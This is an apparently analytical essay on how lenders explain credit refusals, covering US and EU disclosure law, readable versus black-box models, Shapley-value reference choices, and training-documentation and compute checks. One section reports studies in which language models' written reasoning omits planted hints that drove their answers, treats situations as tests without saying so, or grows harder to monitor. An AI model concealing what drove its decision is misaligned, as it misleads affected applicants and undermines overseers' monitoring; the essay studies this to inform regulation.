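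| Factor | This applicant | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from income | 80 | 112 | 90 |
| Points from missed payments | −30 | −9 | −12 |

Compared with people who narrowly passed, the applicant is 32 points short on income and 21 short on missed payments, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 10 points short on income and 18 short on missed payments, so missed payments are the main reason. The difference hardly matters with two factors, because the bank can list both. But if a model has 200 factors, the choice of comparison group can determine which four the bank reports to the applicant.

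The CFPB used to give explicit guidance on how these rules apply to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders they must give specific reasons even if their algorithms make those reasons hard to identify. A second circular, from 2023, applied the same requirement to unusual data. In the passage that Compliance Alliance reproduces, the CFPB said lenders must disclose the factors they actually used, even if these would surprise consumers. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

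The withdrawal left the statute, Regulation B and the official interpretation in place. None of them contains an exception for complex models, so a lender that gives "the algorithm decided" as its reason still breaks the rule. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, responded a day later with a paper on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn guidance. But lenders have lost a clear warning, and they may reasonably wonder how keen the CFPB is to enforce the rule now that it has withdrawn the guidance.

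Other authorities are still active. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. A notice that lists "rental history" would show that the lender used such a record, but not whether the record stood in for a trait such as ethnicity.

Colorado will soon require more of banks than the federal notice rule does. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks there must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that, under rules the state has since adopted, companies that collect debts or service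 existing loans also count as providing financial services. An applicant who can see all the data may discover that a missed payment on their record was someone else's, an error that a list of reasons or a counterfactual might not reveal.

### Whether the law should ask for a justification instead

Górski thinks consumers should be given the reasons that support a decision, rather than an account of how a model reached its result. This follows a distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how somebody reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. Judges aren't expected to report their thought processes during a hearing, but they have to set out the facts and the law and show how the decision follows from them. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert has decided,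 and Górski wants a bank that relies on a scoring agency to meet the same standard.

On this view, the law should require "justifiable AI". The bank's letter would describe the applicant's finances, cite the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and argue that these justify the refusal. The applicant could then challenge a particular step in the argument. Górski calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a bank can formally comply while its customer learns nothing useful.

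Some of the evidence comes from Górski's own earlier studies. Lawyers looked at texts in which software had highlighted the passages that most influenced a model's classification, and they were unsure how to interpret the highlighting. Tax lawyers likewise found technical explanations quite unlike the arguments they normally work with. These findings are good evidence that the raw output of explanation software confuses people outside the field, but weaker evidence against causal explanations in general, since the lawyers were not reading a sentence like "with an income of €50,000 and no missed payments, we would have approved the loan".

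*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports part of Górski's argument. Like Górski, the Court thought that a formula would not help CK and wanted her to be able to contest the decision. A justification can also include reasons for using a particular factor. A US refusal notice may tell an applicant that her car's age counted against her, but the lender never has to defend using it.

A justification can hide the real cause of a decision. Górski accepts that the reasons a judge gives may differ from the biases and intuitions that shaped the ruling. The same could be true of a bank's letter. Suppose the invented model also deducts 20 points for certain postcodes. An applicant with an income of €55,000 and no missed payments would score 610 in any other postcode, but she lives in one of these, so she scores 590 and the bank refuses her. The bank writes that her income is modest for a loan of this size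 and that its lending policy calls for caution. Both statements might be true, yet a neighbour two streets away with the same finances gets the loan. If the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, the letter also conceals possible discrimination.

A judge's written reasons are often the best evidence available, because nobody can rerun the deliberation with one fact changed. The bank, however, can rerun its model with another postcode in seconds, so a rule that only requires it to produce a respectable argument is much harder to defend.

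Górski also suggests that language models could write the justifications from the case data and the output of explanation software. The proposal adds a layer of logical rules because the text that language models produce sometimes contains invented facts. The letters would cost less to produce and would probably be easier to read. But a bank could also produce a persuasive letter for almost any refusal, so checking the letter against what the scoring model did would become more important.

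Prajescu and Confalonieri favour systems that reason by constructing arguments and weighing them against each other. If those arguments produce the decision, the justification is also the cause, and the applicant can challenge both at once. But if another model makes the decision and the arguments come afterwards, they can omit the postcode's influence.

Current law already rules out the bank's evasive letter, because European law requires the principles "actually applied" and the US interpretation requires the factors "actually considered or scored". Legislators could keep that requirement and add Górski's, so that a lender has to name the cause and then justify it. European data protection guidance that Górski cites already does part of this by advising companies to state which categories of data they use and why they consider them pertinent. The bank in the example would have to name the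 postcode in its letter and explain how it relates to repaying a loan.

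## Whether an explanation can be trusted

European and US law both require a bank to name what actually drove its decision, so the bank has to know. Anyone at the bank can find this out from a two-input formula by reading it. But a model made of *gradient-boosted trees* adds up the outputs of what may be hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it, and nobody can follow an application through all of them. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that credit researchers increasingly pair such models with separate software that estimates how much each input contributed. The value of this estimate, called a *post-hoc explanation*, depends on its *faithfulness*, meaning how closely it matches what caused the model's output.

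### Readable models and explained models

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should avoid this position by using models that people can read, which Rudin calls *interpretable*, for high-stakes decisions. Such a model has a restricted form, such as a short list of if-then rules or a few whole-number points to add up. Rudin offers no single definition, because what people can read depends on the field, and instead describes a spectrum. It runs from models that people can follow completely to models with one mild restriction, such as a guarantee that the estimated risk never falls when debt rises.

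One argument against post-hoc explanations is that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched a black-box model in every case, a bank could use the explanation to make its decisions and would not need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

Even an explanation that closely matches a model's predictions may not be faithful to the model, because it can reach those predictions from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model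 that uses race could predict the scores well even if COMPAS never used it. In lending, the same mistake could lead a bank to blame a refusal on the applicant's postcode when its model ignores postcodes, or to leave the postcode out of the explanation when the model uses it.

This argument is weaker against a statement about one person. "With an income of €65,000 we would have approved you" can be exactly true even if the model is very complicated, and the bank can check it by running the model again with that income. Rudin replies that such counterfactuals are a poor basis for high-stakes decisions, partly because people often have to combine a score with facts outside the database. The COMPAS score, for instance, doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see how the score is calculated may not realise that.

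Clerical errors are also more likely with complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms contain at least one mistake. Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that a computer learned from data for Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Its error rates on the county's data were similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone can also see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women, and object to it.

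COMPAS, however, is an imperfect test of the general claim. Rudin notes that, going by its documentation, people could probably read the model if the company published it. The comparison shows that a secret model had no advantage over a simple public one, but not that three rules can replace hundreds of trees.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls it a "myth" that readable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for data like a loan application, where each column has a clear meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other. The team gained more from being able to read the models, which helped them find and correct errors in the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, repeats that most methods perform similarly on tables of data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic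 Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites older work in which simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

A lender may care a lot about the remaining 10%. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, in which combinations of many models consistently gained 3 to 5 points of AUC on credit data. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. A four-point gain means the model ranks four more of every 100 such pairs correctly. Even so, the paper says that logistic regression, a simple weighted sum converted into a probability, remains the norm in regulated consumer lending.

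Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, also thinks that more readable models are regularly less accurate. Schnurr argues that black boxes often do better because they capture complicated relationships that a simpler model has to leave out. A think tank published the paper with support from several of its members, including Amazon and Microsoft.

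Much of the disagreement arises because each side compares different models. *Generalised additive models* fall between a plain weighted sum and hundreds of decision trees in complexity. They fit a separate curve for each input and add up the results. The curve for income might rise steeply up to €40,000 and then flatten, which a single weight can't express. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), these models compete well on tables of data, especially small ones, but lose accuracy where the outcome depends on interactions among many inputs.

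*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of additive models as strong evidence against a trade-off between readability and accuracy. The paper's own experiment compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets but included no black boxes, so it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable method. On the 79 datasets where the task was to choose between two outcomes, such as default or repayment, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not predict which would do best. A bank that tries one readable method and finds it inaccurate has therefore shown very little about the others.

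The effect of a milder restriction on predictive performance is easier to measure. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained boosted trees on five public credit datasets, with and without *monotonicity constraints*, which force the estimated risk to move in the expected direction, for example upwards with debt. The constraints reduced AUC by between almost nothing and 2.9%. The loss was typically below 0.2% on large datasets and reached 2% to 3% on small ones where many inputs had constraints. A large lender can therefore rule out some absurd results with little loss of performance, but the constrained model still has too many trees for anyone to read.

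A model can be hard to read even if it belongs to a family considered readable. Researchers commonly use the term "glass boxes" for additive models that include a surface for each chosen pair of inputs. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that these surfaces are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against what experts know. Koike replaced them with simple bell-shaped surfaces and came close to the standard version's accuracy on six datasets. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that several additive models can predict about equally well and still show visibly different patterns. A bank that reads one of them therefore learns what that model does, but not necessarily how borrowers behave.

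The evidence supports Rudin's view that nobody should assume readable models are much less accurate than opaque ones, but it doesn't rule out some loss of accuracy. A bank can use its own loan records to measure any loss. No readable model can replace a general-purpose language model for drafting letters and writing software, but that doesn't justify using a language model to approve loans, a task for which readable alternatives exist.

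### Shapley values and the missing reference

If a bank does use a model that it can't read, it will often divide the score among the inputs with *Shapley values*, an idea from the theory of cooperative games. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, is based on them. The calculation starts with a reference applicant and replaces her details with the real applicant's, one input at a time. It records how much each replacement changes the score and averages the changes over every possible order. For input i, out of n inputs, the formula is:

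φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of inputs already replaced, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S come from the applicant and the rest come from the reference. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

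The earlier loan formula was 500 + 2 × income (in thousands of euros) − 30 × missed payments, with a pass mark of 600. The refused applicant earned €40,000, had missed one payment and scored 550. Suppose the reference applicant earns €60,000, has missed no payments and scores 620. Changing the reference applicant's income to the refused applicant's lowers the score to 580, and adding the missed payment then lowers it to 550. In the opposite order, the score falls to 590 and then to 550. Income contributes −40 and the missed payment −30 in both orders, so these are also their average contributions, and they add up to the whole 70-point gap.

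The bank would report income as the main reason. Against a different reference applicant, it would report the missed payment:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Due to income | Due to missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60,000, none missed | 620 | −40 | −30 |
| €50,000, none missed | 600 | −20 | −30 |
| €45,000, none missed | 590 | −10 | −30 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, and the arithmetic is correct each time. Requiring a comparison with somebody who passed would not be enough to solve the problem. It would exclude the third reference applicant, whom the bank would also have refused, but not the one in the second row, who just passes with €50,000 and a clean record. Compared with her, the missed payment is the main reason for the refusal. Among reference applicants with no missed payments, the main reason changes at an income of €55,000.

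*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) found the same effect in simulated credit records. One refused applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available credit. Late payment was the largest factor when the applicant was compared with a broad group of people who had narrowly passed, but credit use came first when the comparison was with people who had passed despite more similar payment histories, and who used 27% of their credit on average. The second comparison may be more useful to someone who can't erase a late payment, but both are legitimate, and US rules accept more than one comparison group.

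Averaging over orders matters when inputs interact. Suppose the bank deducts another 20 points from anyone who has missed a payment and earns less than €50,000. The applicant now scores 530. Replacing the €60,000 reference income with the applicant's changes the score by −40 if done first and by −60 if done second, an average of −50. The same method gives the missed payment −40. It splits the extra 20 points equally, although neither input alone would have triggered the deduction. This is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the bank's model implies that each input caused half of the deduction.

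Exact calculation can also take a lot of computation. With 20 inputs, the formula requires 524,288 comparisons for each input, so software relies on shortcuts for particular kinds of model or on sampling, which adds error.

### Different methods, different answers

Sudjianto and Burakov also show why two methods can disagree about the same record. If a credit file lists the same late payment twice, under two headings, a method that removes one entry at a time gives each a value of zero, because the other entry still contains the information. A method that averages over the orders in which entries can be added gives each entry half of the payment's effect. An applicant who received the first result might conclude that her late payment did not matter.

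An explanation can also depend on the scale used to calculate it. In one of their examples, the missing information could mean a risk of either 50% or about 98%, with equal probability. Averaging the two risks gives 74%. Averaging their log odds, the scale on which many credit models add up the effects of their inputs, and converting back gives 88%. Both calculations are correct, but they could produce letters that rank the reasons differently.

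Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, try to score how well explanation methods satisfy the Act. From 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods, they kept the ten that at least ten surveys mentioned. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether its explanations name only the inputs that matter, whether they leave any out, and whether similar cases get similar explanations. A legal expert among them determined which properties each duty in the Act demands. They gave mandatory properties full weight and others less, and excluded methods unsuited to a duty, such as one that describes a model only in general when the duty requires explaining a single decision.

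SHAP ranked first for all three groups of duties in the study. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, its ratings convert to 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, which average 0.80. LIME, another popular method, approximates the model around one case with a simple weighted sum. It received the lowest possible rating for stability because its random sampling can give different explanations for the same case.

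Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, ranks second for Article 86 with a score of 0.68, which shows a weakness in the scoring. It has the lowest rating for stability, which the researchers treat as mandatory under that article. Because they average the categories, its perfect mark for brevity makes up for its low mark for stability. A regulator that copied this formula could approve a method that gives the same applicant a different reason when it is run again.

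The ratings are expert judgments based on published research, with no new tests on real systems. ChatGPT proposed the first set, and the researchers changed every rating. They describe the scores as relative to the ten methods and say that a high score does not prove compliance. The ranking held when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but that check does not cover errors in the ratings. SHAP's top marks for faithfulness also assume exact values, without specifying which reference applicant to use.

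DiCE, a tool that searches for counterfactuals, also got the lowest rating for stability. That matters after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because a bank that generates many counterfactuals can choose which one the customer sees. Sovrano and colleagues add that people can manipulate some explanation methods to produce misleading results, so a regulator can't simply trust a bank's explanation software.

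### Reasons that language models write

Many current language models write a passage of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If a bank asked one to assess loan applications, this passage might cite the applicant's income and debts and look like the explanation the law requires. But it may not have led to the model's recommendation.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Researchers can ask for an answer before the model has written any reasoning, or replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning. They can also insert a mistake, which should affect the answer if the model relies on the reasoning. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning should not affect the answer.

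Another test is to plant a misleading hint in the question, such as a suggestion that a wrong answer is correct. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation would mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. It also cites evidence that reasoning models' explanations are more faithful than those of other models, though still far from perfect.

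*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined whether a model's working and its visible answer match. The study gave 12 openly available models 498 exam questions with six kinds of misleading hint, and kept the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The working and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, with rates ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Some models may have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint, so not every case proves that the hint had an effect. Still, a bank that keeps only the visible answer may lose evidence about what influenced that answer.

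These rates come from exam questions, so a bank can't use them to estimate how often its own system would leave out a postcode. But they show that a fluent explanation can omit the factor that decided the answer, and that the rate of omission varies too much between models for one figure to cover them all.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for a faithful explanation. For a loan recommendation, the written reasoning must be enough to determine the recommendation, it must include everything in the application that affected the recommendation, and changing it must change the recommendation. Suppose the model refuses an applicant because of her postcode but writes a paragraph about her modest income. The paragraph seems to meet the first condition, because a reader might correctly predict the refusal from it. It fails the second because it omits the postcode, which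 affected the result.

*Position* (2026) describes a test that a bank could run without looking inside the model. The bank changes the factor that the model described as decisive in its reasoning and checks whether the model behaves as that reasoning implied. If the model wrote that an income of €40,000 was too low and that €65,000 would be enough, the bank can submit the same application with €65,000. A second refusal would show that the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. An approval would be weaker evidence for the stated reason, because an unchanged factor may also have mattered. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem in earlier research, where models that appeared faithful were still hard to monitor because they left out key factors.

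### What researchers can see inside a model

The alternative to trusting the text is to examine the calculations. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out how a neural network's internal parts produce its output. The most ambitious version would give a complete account of a model, roughly what a strict demand for explanation would require. Two leading companies have moved away from that goal.

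In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to more practical problems. In 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

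Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A rule that accepted written reasoning as evidence could therefore become less useful, even if every company kept following it.

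Researchers have made more progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers called *activations*. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe those numbers in text and a second copy to reconstruct them from the text alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must have carried. Researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so they checked these findings with other methods.

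In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use internal activity to address a problem closer to the bank's. They trace how pieces of reasoning develop through a model's layers and train a separate program to recognise when the written account departs from them. Such a detector could help find doubtful explanations, although it can also make mistakes.

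Lindsey argues that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. The reliability of these tools is less certain. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Many had given up on this because neurons seemed to do unrelated jobs. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion to the design of those early models. With ordinary improvements, 99% to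 100% of the neurons in that model's last layer became easy to interpret. Even if the hypothesis is right, someone would still have to combine the roles of an enormous number of neurons into a reason that a loan applicant could use.

### What a rule could specify

A regulator can't usefully order a company to fully explain how a large language model works, because nobody knows how to do that. But it can set requirements for particular uses, and lending is a good candidate.

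Rudin proposed barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. Rudin also proposed a weaker rule that would let companies use a black box but require them to report how accurate readable methods were. Schnurr prefers guidance for each area of use on when a readable model is necessary and when a post-hoc explanation is enough.

The strict rule needs to define "readable" by more than the name of a method, given Koike's objection to glass boxes that nobody can interpret. One test would be to give loan officers the model and some applications, and see whether they can work out the scores and say what would change them. The rule also needs a margin for "equally well", such as one point of AUC, because otherwise a bank could defend any black box with a trivial gain. Because Billa and colleagues found no readable method that reliably performs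 best, the bank should have to try several before claiming that none is good enough.

For loan scoring, the weaker rule seems like the better first step. It forces banks to do the comparison, takes little work beyond training a few more models, and would give regulators the figures they need to decide whether a ban is justified. If the reports show that most lenders gain almost nothing from using opaque models, the case for the strict rule becomes much stronger.

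If a bank keeps using a black-box model, a rule could require it to disclose the reference group it compares an applicant with to produce its list of reasons. The bank should have to choose that group before it sees the application and use the same one for all applicants in the same position. This would stop it from picking whichever comparison gives the least embarrassing reason. Applicants could also see that a reason such as "compared with people who narrowly passed, your income counted most" is a claim only about that comparison.

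A faithfulness test could check the reasons themselves. For a counterfactual, the bank makes the specified change and runs the model again. For a list of reasons, it changes the listed factors to see whether they matter, then unlisted ones, such as the postcode, to see whether the list omits anything. The bank has to check scores as well as decisions. If the invented applicant had no missed payment, her score would rise from 550 to 580, still too low for approval, and a bank that recorded only the refusal would wrongly conclude that the missed payment was irrelevant. A language model can give different answers to the same application, so the bank would have to repeat each test and compare how often the answer changes.

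The last element is a permitted error rate. If a bank refuses 20,000 people a year, it sends 2,000 of them a wrong reason when 10% of its explanations fail the test, and 200 when 1% fail. A modest sample is enough to check such a limit. If the bank tests 300 randomly chosen explanations and none fails, it can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. The choice of limit is a value judgment, but setting one would at least stop a bank from calling its explanations "generally reliable" without counting the failures.

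A bank that uses the two-input formula meets any such limit if it copies the calculation correctly. A bank that lets a language model recommend refusals would have to retest the model with each new version. If the bank can't keep the error rate below the limit, it could still use the language model to summarise the applicant's documents and leave the decision to a model that its staff can read.

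## What evidence of training a regulator could demand

A bank can find out that a postcode affects its model's result by changing the postcode in an application and running the model again. An examiner needs training records to learn how the postcode got into the model and whether anyone noticed the problem before launch and let it pass, because the test can't show either.

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require a bank with a loan-scoring model to follow the data rules in Article 10 and keep the technical documentation described in Annex IV. The Act already requires the developer of a general-purpose language model to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. California also requires a published summary of training data, but only for generative AI, so its law covers the language model but not the loan-scoring model.

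The language model's developer can meet its documentation duty by filling in the Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts wrote the code, and signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance. But following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory broke the law.

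Twenty-one companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, they must explain how their own methods comply, for example by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information.

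### Purpose, design choices and data

The earliest record a regulator could demand is a statement of what the system is for and why its designers made it the way they did. For example, a bank with ten years of loan records could train a model to predict which borrowers will default or which loans will make a profit. A borrower who pays late every month, with a fee each time, might do badly on the first measure and well on the second. The list on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page requires the bank to write down what the system "is designed to optimise for", along with its key design choices and the reasons for them. An auditor can check the stated aim against the training code, which has to contain the aim actually used.

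A developer's reasons for its training choices are harder to check, because it can make them up afterwards. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that dataset documentation presents improvised decisions as a coherent account. The Model Documentation Form recommends 200 words on how and why the developer made its key choices, which is plenty for such an account. Dated meeting notes and records of rejected alternatives are better evidence, because nobody wrote them for the regulator.

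A list of data sources supports the developer's claim that it had a right to the data, and outsiders can check parts of the list. A credit bureau, for example, knows whether it licensed its files to the bank. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the bank must also record the original purpose of collecting any personal data it uses, so a data protection authority can see whether information that customers gave for a fraud check ended up in a loan score. But confirming entries can't prove that the list is complete, and a single unlisted source would show that it isn't.

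The public sees less about a language model's training data than the regulator does. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the developer names its main datasets and describes the rest in general terms. For text scraped from the web, it lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, though a small developer can list fewer. That list will probably include a national newspaper but not a photographer's small website. The notice recommends, but doesn't require, that developers answer when people like the photographer ask whether their sites were scraped. Developers can also keep the proportions of their data mix secret. The AI Office checks whether they filled in the template correctly, but not whether a particular work went into the model.

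California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of their training data covering the twelve items listed in *Civil Code section 3111*. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer first used them. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal explain in *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) that the law also applies to companies that fine-tune a model, so a bank that fine-tunes one for a public mortgage chatbot has to post its own summary. The law calls for a "high-level" summary without defining the term, and it has no compliance mechanism, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025).

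The developer then filters and labels the raw data. To label loan records, someone has to decide what counts as a default, such as 90 days without a payment. A bank that chooses 30 days teaches its model to treat more people as bad borrowers. An auditor can take a few hundred stored records, apply the written rule and see whether the labels match. Filters are harder to verify, because a description of a filter only shows that the developer tried to remove something. If one million of ten billion documents are harmful, a filter that catches 99% of them leaves 10,000 in the data. To estimate how many remain, an auditor needs samples of both what the filter kept and what it removed.

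Even a full account of the filter doesn't cover pages that were never collected. Orr points out that the public doesn't know how the big developers' web crawlers choose pages, and that earlier research found such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites.

A bank that builds its loan system on another company's language model must, under Article 10, examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination. However, the Model Documentation Form reserves the developer's account of its own bias checks for regulators. The bank can ask for more information, and a developer that signed the code must normally supply what the bank needs to meet its legal duties within 14 days. This obligation is subject to trade secrets, so the two companies may disagree about what the developer must share.

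### Code and computing power

Training code and settings, such as the order of the data and the size of each adjustment to the parameters, support the claim that a particular procedure produced the model. Engineers can read the code, run it on a small scale and look for steps the developer didn't mention, but they can't tell from the code alone whether this version is the one that ran. Annex IV requires a description of the methods and steps, and the form recommends 400 words on the training process, but neither routinely requires developers to hand over the code.

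AI systems may do some of the work of building a model. In October 2026 the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the US government require firms to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). If an AI agent wrote a data filter, there may be no employee who remembers why it drops certain documents. The agent's log may be the only record of the reason, and language models' explanations don't always reflect the real reasons for their output.

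*Compute* here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models* explains that the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. US state laws define frontier models by a threshold of 10^26. Compute is unusually easy to check, because an examiner can calculate it from the model and again from the machines used to train it.

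The following figures are illustrative. Take a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 17 trillion *tokens*, the word fragments that language models read. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters:

6 × 10^12 parameters × 1.7 × 10^13 tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 operations

Now suppose the developer used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for 150 days, or about 1.3 × 10^7 seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume they achieved 40% of their maximum:

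20,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 0.4 × 1.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 operations

The figures match. If the records instead showed the same chips training for 300 days, the chips would have done about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, twice what the declared model needs.

That wouldn't prove that the developer lied. The Commission's guidelines allow an estimate to be out by 30%, so two honest estimates could differ by a factor of almost 1.9 (1.3 divided by 0.7). Developers also don't have to count the computation used for safety evaluations or failed experiments. But the extra operations could equally have gone into undeclared data or a second model. The examiner would ask for a list of every job that ran on those chips, then compare it with records the developer didn't write, such as electricity bills or a cloud company's invoices.

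If the chips could instead have done only half of the declared work, the developer may have started from another company's model. The form requires the developer to name any such model.

This check depends on utilisation and on how many parameters the model uses for each token, and the form has no field for either. If utilisation is 30% instead of 40%, the estimate from the machines falls to 0.8 × 10^26, and at 50% it rises to 1.3 × 10^26. A developer who can choose the utilisation can therefore make the two figures agree, so an examiner should ask for measurements. The form does have a field for total parameters, but many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model uses a tenth of them, the first calculation comes out ten times too high.

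Only the AI Office gets figures precise enough for the check. National authorities see the number of parameters as a range, the highest being "more than one trillion", and the compute only to the nearest power of ten. An authority examining a bank's loan system therefore needs the AI Office's help to do this calculation for the language model the system is built on.

### Intermediate versions, tests and signatures

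During a long training run, developers save copies of the parameters, called *checkpoints*, at intervals, mostly so that they don't lose months of work in a crash. Checkpoints support the claim that the final model was trained from the declared starting point. They can also help to locate a fault. If a chatbot's answers are fair across postcodes at the end of February but unfair at the end of March, the examiner can start with the data it trained on in March.

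An examiner needs access to the parameters and some chips to test checkpoints. Storage is a smaller problem, because a checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and storing a hundred of them costs very little compared with 20,000 chips. Neither the EU lists nor California's specifically require developers to keep any checkpoints. A developer could also delete those that reflect badly on it, so a rule should set in advance the interval at which checkpoints must be kept.

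Test results support claims about performance, and an auditor who has the same version of the system and the same test data can repeat the tests. Annex IV requires accuracy figures for the groups on whom the bank will use the system, together with test logs and all test reports. Requiring all the reports matters because the bank could otherwise run many tests and show only the best result. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests.

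Annex IV also requires the responsible people to date and sign the test reports. The signature identifies someone who can answer for the evidence, and the date lets an auditor check whether that person signed before the results came in. A signed report doesn't prove that the signer read it or had the power to stop the launch. Records of objections and delayed releases are better evidence of both.

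The table shows how much of this the current rules cover.

| Record | Annex IV and Article 10 (loan model) | Model Documentation Form (language model) | EU public summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | Aim, choices, reasons, trade-offs | Intended uses, short rationale | No | How data serve the purpose |
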